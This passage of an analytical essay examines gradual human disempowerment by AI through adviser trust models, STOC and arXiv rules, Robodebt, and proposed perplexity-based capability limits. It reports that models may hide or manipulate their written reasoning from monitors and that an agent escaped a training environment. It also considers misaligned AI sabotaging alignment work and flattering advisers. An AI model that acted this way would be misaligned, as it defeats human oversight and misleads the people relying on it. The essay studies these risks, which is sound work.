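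Kulveit still thinks representatives would help somewhat, but his best guess is that people would also need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. The remedy would then depend on the state, which is one of the institutions people risk losing control of.

### How well aligned an adviser has to be

No adviser is perfectly aligned with the person it advises. People use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari, the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and colleagues (2026) work out when it makes sense to rely on an imperfectly aligned agent. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person relying on it, and its "reach", meaning which problems and options it has access to.

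In one of their examples, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take the result, or leave it and get nothing. If she decides on her own, she opens it and earns $2 on average. Bob knows one amount that is not in the box. The table shows what Alice earns on average if she lets him decide.

| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | $2.00 |
| Bob, if he wants what Alice wants | $2.33 |
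| Bob, if opening the box also brings him a private gain of $4 or a private loss of $3, with equal probability | $1.92 |

Bob knows more than Alice in both cases, but his private interests make her better off deciding for herself. She also has to decide without knowing whether he currently has a reason to open too many boxes or too few.

Reach can make up for misalignment. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same knowledge and values, but Alice can choose from only three boxes, while Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns about $0.67 on average and Bob earns $1.90. She could pay him $1 a box and still have more than she would earn alone. Similarly, a machine that can read every pension record may be worth using even if it slightly favours its vendor, because it finds problems that no official would have looked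 for. Greater reach could also hurt the ministry if it gave the machine options such as manipulating officials.

Trusting an agent with every possible problem is much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues show that even if the two share the same values, the principal must have what they call total trust:

*E*ₚ[*X* | *E*ₐ(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*

Here *E*ₚ is what the principal expects and *E*ₐ is what the agent expects. If the minister learns that the adviser expects a reform to save at least $1 billion, the minister must expect at least $1 billion too, and the same must hold for any other question. The condition is stricter if their values may differ, because whenever the minister would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the adviser believes and wants, the adviser must also prefer that action. In practice this requires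 near-perfect alignment.

Trusting an agent with only some problems requires much less agreement than trusting it with all of them. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain before every wet day and 40% before every dry one is far too cautious, but someone who would otherwise guess 50% every day should let the forecaster make all their bets on rain. The same person might be unwise to trust the forecaster with their savings.

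The case for loyal advisers needs something between these two. A minister who asks an adviser only whether the ministry is losing control of its machines trusts it with one kind of problem, but an unusually difficult one, because the minister has few past answers to check and the adviser's maker may profit from a reassuring answer. If the minister also asks whom to trust, which laws to pass and how to stay in office, that comes close to trusting the adviser with everything.

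The framework assumes that both parties weigh probabilities and payoffs perfectly, which neither ministers nor current AI systems do. It also requires the minister to estimate how accurate and aligned the adviser is, whereas Aghion and Tirole's model of authority treats alignment as known. A minister who overestimates the adviser's alignment will trust it too much.

An adviser's influence can also grow after people have tested it. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its answers lead the user to stop second-guessing it. Suppose 1% of an adviser's answers are bad, and a minister at first accepts 10% of those without checking and catches the rest. Then one in every thousand answers is bad and takes effect. After years of good advice, the minister accepts 90% of the bad answers without checking, and the figure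 rises to nine in a thousand, although the machine has not changed. Testing the adviser before the minister began using it would not have revealed this increase.

### Whether advisers will be good enough

Developers cannot yet reliably train a machine to this standard. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a report from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Reading a model's written reasoning may also catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

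Davidson expects partial misalignment either to shrink greatly or to turn into a more obvious danger. If AI systems are fairly well aligned with their developers, millions of them could work on improving alignment, and each improvement would help with the next. If they are badly misaligned, they might sabotage that work, which is the more familiar danger of machines that seek power. The slow loss of control that Kulveit describes differs most from that danger when alignment stays somewhere in between for years, which Davidson doubts would happen.

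Some evidence supports the hopeful view. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the misbehaviour, also worked on larger models, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But these failures all have public tests that show whether a method has worked. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from problems where researchers must rely on fallible human judgement and could miss an automated researcher's errors. Advice about whether a government is slowly losing control of itself seems closer to the second kind of problem.

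Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, companies know how to build truthful advisers but stop selling them, because customers prefer machines that flatter them and their political side. Governments want machines that justify whatever they are doing to compete. The companies eventually persuade themselves that their products are truthful, so even the owners have nobody to warn them. The few people who still want the truth are easily outvoted.

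He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still did not consider it a large threat. One of his reasons was that AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and this truthfulness might well carry over to questions people cannot check. Lindsey's observation about alignment training is a reason to doubt that it would. Even if an adviser had been accurate about pension law for years, that would be only weak evidence that it would answer truthfully when the minister asked whether to keep relying on it.

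### Aligning institutions as well as machines

If loyal machines can serve institutions that treat people badly, the institutions need attention too. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Duvenaud co-wrote, proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. Its main example is someone who joins a social network for meaningful connection. The network records this as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. Each layer can serve the next faithfully, and the user can still end up scrolling compulsively.

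The paper traces much of the problem to how machines and institutions represent what people want. A record of someone's choices can make an addiction look like a value. A written principle such as "be helpful" does not settle how to respond when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The paper instead proposes "thick models of value", which would also record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. It compares these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what they say.

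In an early trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was thinking about having an abortion. An AI interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in such a choice. Some who began with a religious instruction went on to mention whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow, and the researchers combined the judgements into a map of the group's values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

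*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes using such models to change what institutions reward. An intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how much the customers' lives improved by their own standards. AI representatives could also negotiate with a company before it got permits for a construction project that would displace a town.

The paper describes thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It does not settle how to build a measure of people's flourishing that companies cannot manipulate, who should bear the risk when results take years to appear, or how to tell an adviser that helps people think about their values from one that subtly manipulates them. A pensions ministry would face all of these problems at once. It would also have to deal with workers and pensioners who understood each other's values perfectly and still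 disagreed about who should pay.

The paper also discusses how AI representatives could remain democratically legitimate when they act too fast for people to oversee them in real time. Voters could state their values beforehand and learn afterwards what their representatives had agreed to, much as they do with politicians. But if the agreement was too complicated for voters to follow, they would need another machine to check whether their representatives had kept to those values.

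## How institutions adapt, and whether they can do so in time

Institutions change when enough people object to what they do. Workers strike, courts overrule ministers, and parliaments ban things they allowed the year before. If people respond like this whenever they begin to lose control, machines may not replace human knowledge as freely as stated in the second premise. One institution may also be able to repair another, contrary to the fifth premise.

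But an institution can adapt too late, for example if a ministry decides to bring back human reviewers after the last of them has retired.

### How people react to a new technology

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe the pressures on a society but leave out most of its reactions. He names several social mechanisms, meaning processes that recur when people deal with new technologies.

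How institutions adapt to a technology depends partly on how people interpret it. People act on what they believe about the technology, and their actions have real effects even if the belief is wrong. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. If the public blames machines for a wave of layoffs, it may demand restrictions on AI even if bad management caused the layoffs.

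Beliefs can also lead people to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce two opposing camps. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies would defend the technology, and people who have lost work or independence would fight it. The second camp might be better organised than the machine-breakers, because many of its members would be skilled professionals.

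Some choices are hard to reverse once people have built on them. An 1846 law set the track width for Britain's new railways, and the choice of an AI supplier could similarly bind a ministry. Countries also start from different laws and habits, so they will probably adopt AI at different speeds. In private life, some people may grow attached to machines that look after them. Others may resent the machines and try to win back freedom they feel they are losing, a response psychologists call reactance.

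Jedlička thinks these mechanisms could together cause a "social singularity", a sudden change in society brought about by the expectation of superhuman AI. It could happen before anyone built such a system. The expectation might even lead people to prevent the system from being built, which would make the prediction false.

He makes a good case that the future will not be smooth, but people could still lose control. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry kept its machines. American film and television writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. The strike worked because studios could not make new shows for long without writers. That is the kind of implicit control people lose as machines take over their work. Protest is likely to achieve most while employers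 and governments still need the protesters.

Several of the mechanisms could also speed up the loss of control. Attachment makes people less willing to give up a machine, and dependence on one supplier makes it harder to do so. Reactance requires people to notice they are losing something, and pensioners might not notice if regulations became slightly worse for them each year.

Differences between countries are more encouraging. If one country kept human officials and its neighbour did not, voters could compare the results, and the neighbour could turn to the first country for experts if its machines failed. This would help only if the first country could keep its officials despite competition from its neighbour.

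Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen those in power for decades, and that people could permanently lose control of AI even while living with it peacefully. His argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that the decline would be gradual than to doubt that it would happen.

### Rules that keep people informed

Some scientific institutions have already changed their rules so that people keep understanding the work they publish. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, did so because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its program committee describes the changes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and name their authors, and an author of each paper must explain it in a video. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

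The rules allow machines to do the work but make it embarrassing for people to submit work they cannot explain. This aim is sensible, but an author could rehearse a script that a machine wrote. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports a stricter idea from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them. It would be much harder to fake answers to unexpected questions.

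STOC's limit on papers per author has not kept the total down. The conference drew about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, but its public list for 2027 showed 1,665. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv also rose after it began limiting each person to two a month on 1 October 2026, a measure it called a stopgap. It received 42,152 papers that month, compared with 40,363 in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have been higher without the limit. But at two papers each, that many submissions would take at least 21,000 people, so moderators would be overloaded even if everyone obeyed the rule.

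A parliament could apply STOC's idea to the pensions ministry by requiring the minister to explain each reform to a committee and answer questions without a machine's help. The ministry could then pass reforms no faster than the minister could learn to explain them. The rule would delay some good reforms, and it would work only if someone on the committee could tell a correct explanation from one that was merely fluent. STOC's reviewers can do that because they are experts in the same field.

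Researchers value STOC's approval partly because it is hard to get, so STOC also faces little competitive pressure to drop its rules. However, a freight company that made its managers explain every price would lose customers to companies that didn't.

### Decisions reserved for people

Governments can also declare that only people may make certain decisions. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military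 SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. So neither government has accepted a duty that the other could enforce.

On 21 November, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start writing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that reaching this agreement took 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by October 2027, about a year before the text is due.

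Some domestic rules are firmer. Albania's constitution already bars machines from serving as ministers, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding once it applies.

Even a binding rule of this kind determines only who makes the decision. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target a machine has chosen meets a requirement for human involvement, and so does the pensions minister who signs a draft. The rule still has some value, because it identifies a person whom a court can question and who can refuse. The officers who held back in Leipzig in 1989 could do so because the decision was theirs. But a person who knows much less than the machine will rarely know when to refuse.

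### Limits on the machines

Companies could slow AI development instead of helping people keep up with it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for this in September 2026. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants mandatory safety standards, which independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

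Pachocki's main reason is that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning. The company has tried to reward only results, not the written steps, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in those steps. He attributes the decline to models being able to do more without writing anything down, getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and now mixing it with messages to people and other machines, which OpenAI often does have to supervise.

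He thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Competition is another obstacle. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, three weeks before his essay appeared.

#### A limit based on prediction

In November Pachocki proposed "common limits" that AI companies would agree not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it receives any further training. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that it gave to each token that actually came next, then

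log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear between scores of about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which ones.

Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would also account for more efficient training methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing its scores even though they help its competitors. OpenAI's decision to publish them is some evidence that companies don't always put competition first.

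The scores also suggest that institutions may have little time to adapt. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, estimates that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would take more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below its current score at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one. It has published scores for only 13 models, so the next few could change the estimate of the recent rate considerably.

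On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea of limiting how far AI may exceed people. They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Utah's acne pilot follows a similar principle on a small scale. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

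#### Objections to the measure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded four days later by publishing his company's scores and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also gives reasons not to base a limit on perplexity alone. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because they learn skills, such as solving science problems, in a second stage of training called reinforcement learning. Companies could easily manipulate it. And a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through more reinforcement learning.

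Pachocki's own essay makes that last objection more serious. He warns that a model with apparently good values can learn to bend them if developers train it hard enough to achieve difficult goals. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies towards the kind of training that he thinks can undo alignment.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log probability of −900. The one that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.69, while the one that divides it into 1,800 scores 0.50 and appears to be far past the limit. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need a shared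 test text, since OpenAI's published scores come from its own private code.

These are technical problems that companies could probably solve. Agreeing on when people understand a model well enough to pass a limit would be harder. A company that wanted to continue would have a strong incentive to say it understood the model well enough, and an outside auditor would need both access to the model and enough knowledge to dispute that claim.

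Others want a longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Spreading power would guard against a takeover by a few people, but more parties would have to keep to the delay. OpenAI faces the same difficulty in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it favors competition as a protection against concentrated power but also asks competitors to accept common limits.

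A limit on AI capabilities, if it worked, would keep machines from getting too far ahead for people to check, but it would not stop institutions from replacing people with the machines they already have. A pensions ministry could replace its experts with 2026 models even if no one ever trained a better one, so it would need its own rules for keeping people in practice.

Governments may also struggle to find time for such rules. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects much AI policy to emerge during overlapping emergencies. His example is the effort to fix serious security flaws that AI systems had found in core internet infrastructure. A slow loss of expertise in a pensions ministry would seem less urgent than such emergencies.

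### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people corrected a government system that harmed them, and how long it took. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The system was much simpler than modern AI. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

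Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would spread their yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, counting A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when they had no work. It would then flag them as having hidden income and owing money. Officials had previously investigated mismatches with reported income themselves, but now the person had to prove the system wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

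The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way, without a legal basis. Its lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income would not comply with the law. By early 2017 recipients were complaining publicly, and Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, was warning her superiors. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it continued the scheme. An appeal would have brought the question before a more public hearing.

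The Australian government stopped defending Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, from whom it had claimed about A$2,750. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation later that year and another A$475 million in September 2025. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

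People eventually stopped the scheme because recipients and officials noticed the mistake, a court could judge it, and the government could end the practice and return the money. The table covers how well each of these steps would work if officials knew far less than the system did.

| What correction required | What happened with Robodebt | If officials knew far less than the system |
|---|---|---|
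| Recipients who notice | They compared the debts with their payslips | Works for simple facts such as income, but not for complex judgements about eligibility |
| Officials who notice | Taylor knew how to investigate a claim herself | Mostly fails once nobody has done the work |
| Courts that can judge | The law required evidence of actual income | Works where a court can demand evidence or reasons that people understand |
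| Officials who can reverse it | The government stopped averaging and gave refunds | Refunds still work, but recalculating each case may need a machine |

Courts look the most durable. A judge doesn't have to understand a machine to rule that the government must prove a debt before collecting it. If the government couldn't give reasons a person could follow, the court could cancel the decision on that ground alone. Judges would have to be willing to do this even when the machine was usually right, and cancelling a decision would not help them find the correct one.

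Robodebt also shows that knowing about a mistake is not enough to stop it. The mistake was simple arithmetic and some officials understood it from the start, yet it took more than four years to stop. Officials who wanted to continue would have a much better excuse if nobody could explain the system's mistakes. The people affected were mostly poor and had little economic power, but a court still protected them. Legal rights can therefore protect people whose labour the government hardly needs, at least in a country where the government obeys its courts.

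### Whether institutions can repair each other

Robodebt is a counterexample to the strongest form of the fifth premise, because one part of the state repaired the damage another had done. The premise is more plausible when machines weaken several institutions at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence government and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people.

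They also argue that using one institution to protect people from another may only shift the burden, as when income support makes families depend on the state instead of on employers. A single government decision could then cut all of these families' incomes, which no one decision could do when people worked for thousands of employers.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,050 to $1,022 because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he had the power to do so. Most Alaskans used the dividend to supplement their wages, but if it had been their whole income, one veto would have halved it. They would have had to rely on the state's political system to protect their income, though they could still have voted against the governor afterwards.

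Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry to show how companies can influence a government, and its history also shows that other institutions can respond. The industry delayed regulation for decades, but researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, governments eventually warned the public and raised taxes, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 American states at least $206 billion over 25 years. The share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40% in the mid-1960s to under 12%. The response to tobacco depended on scientists who understood the evidence and did not work for the industry.

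The settlement also made the states depend on the tobacco industry. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that this might prevent it from paying the states. Dozens of states that had sued the industry to protect the public asked the court to reduce the bond, because they now needed the industry to stay in business. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies could end up in the same position.

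#### When a good start is enough

Defenders of existing institutions can reply that institutions which start out fairly well aligned with the public may keep each other that way. A government that answers to its voters makes companies behave better, and companies that need workers pay wages that let people support newspapers, unions and political parties.

As a simple model, suppose government and business each have 100 failings. Each year, each corrects 20% of its own failings but acquires new ones equal to 10% of the other's, for example through lobbying or bad laws. After one year each has 90 failings, and after ten years about 35. If automation reduces self-correction from 20% to 5%, each has 105 after one year and about 163 after ten. The influence between them is the same in both cases, but failings decline only if each institution corrects its own faster than it acquires new ones from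 the other.

In the second case, starting with 50 failings instead of 100 would gain institutions only about 14 years, so a good start doesn't protect them indefinitely if they are losing the ability to correct themselves.

The result changes if institutions mostly correct each other instead of spreading their failings. If each of the two institutions removed only 5% of its own failings but also removed 10% of the other's and added none, both would improve. The reply is therefore sound as long as courts, regulators and voters reduce each other's mistakes more than lobbyists add to them. In the Robodebt case, the court could act because its judges did not depend on the department's machines. If judges, regulators and ministers all relied on the same supplier, they might stop finding one another's mistakes.

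### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest four areas of work: measuring how much influence people have, preventing AI systems from gaining too much of it, strengthening people's influence, and learning how to align whole societies of people and machines.

The easiest first step is measurement. One obvious measure is the share of national income that goes to workers, which has been so steady in the United States that a large fall would be easy to see. But the fall might come too late to be a useful warning, since companies can stop hiring young people while total pay keeps growing. The measure also wouldn't show a loss of control if a minister still earned a full salary but only signed drafts written by machines.

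Direct tests would be more informative. They could show whether a ministry's officials catch planted errors, how many claims the ministry could process in a week without machines, and whether changing an instruction changes the result. An auditor would have to run these tests, because a ministry that scored itself could count every signature as a human decision.

Rules and taxes could prevent AI systems from gaining too much influence, but companies and countries that adopted them when others did not might fall behind. A tax on AI would also give the government a reason to want more AI, much as the tobacco settlement gave states a reason to protect tobacco companies. A government could reduce this problem by putting the revenue into a fund it could not spend freely.

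Governments could strengthen people's influence by setting up citizens' assemblies with their own experts, giving people machine representatives, or building up local institutions as Myerson suggests. These measures would be worth having even if the five premises turned out to be wrong. They would be most useful if they gave people information that did not come from the machines they were trying to control.

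Aligning whole societies is the least developed idea. Researchers would have to predict how large numbers of people, companies, governments and machines affect one another, and they cannot yet do this well for people alone. Such alignment may be necessary in the long run, but no government could adopt it as a policy now.

If machines replace professionals over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions may have time to try these remedies and correct their mistakes. If it happens within a few years, the remedies that one body can adopt alone are much more likely to be in place in time. OpenAI could pause its own training, and STOC could change its rules for the next conference, while the UN talks took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. A pensions ministry could start testing its reviewers on its own within a month. If the tests showed it needed more experienced reviewers, it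 would have to find them among people who had already spent years deciding claims.
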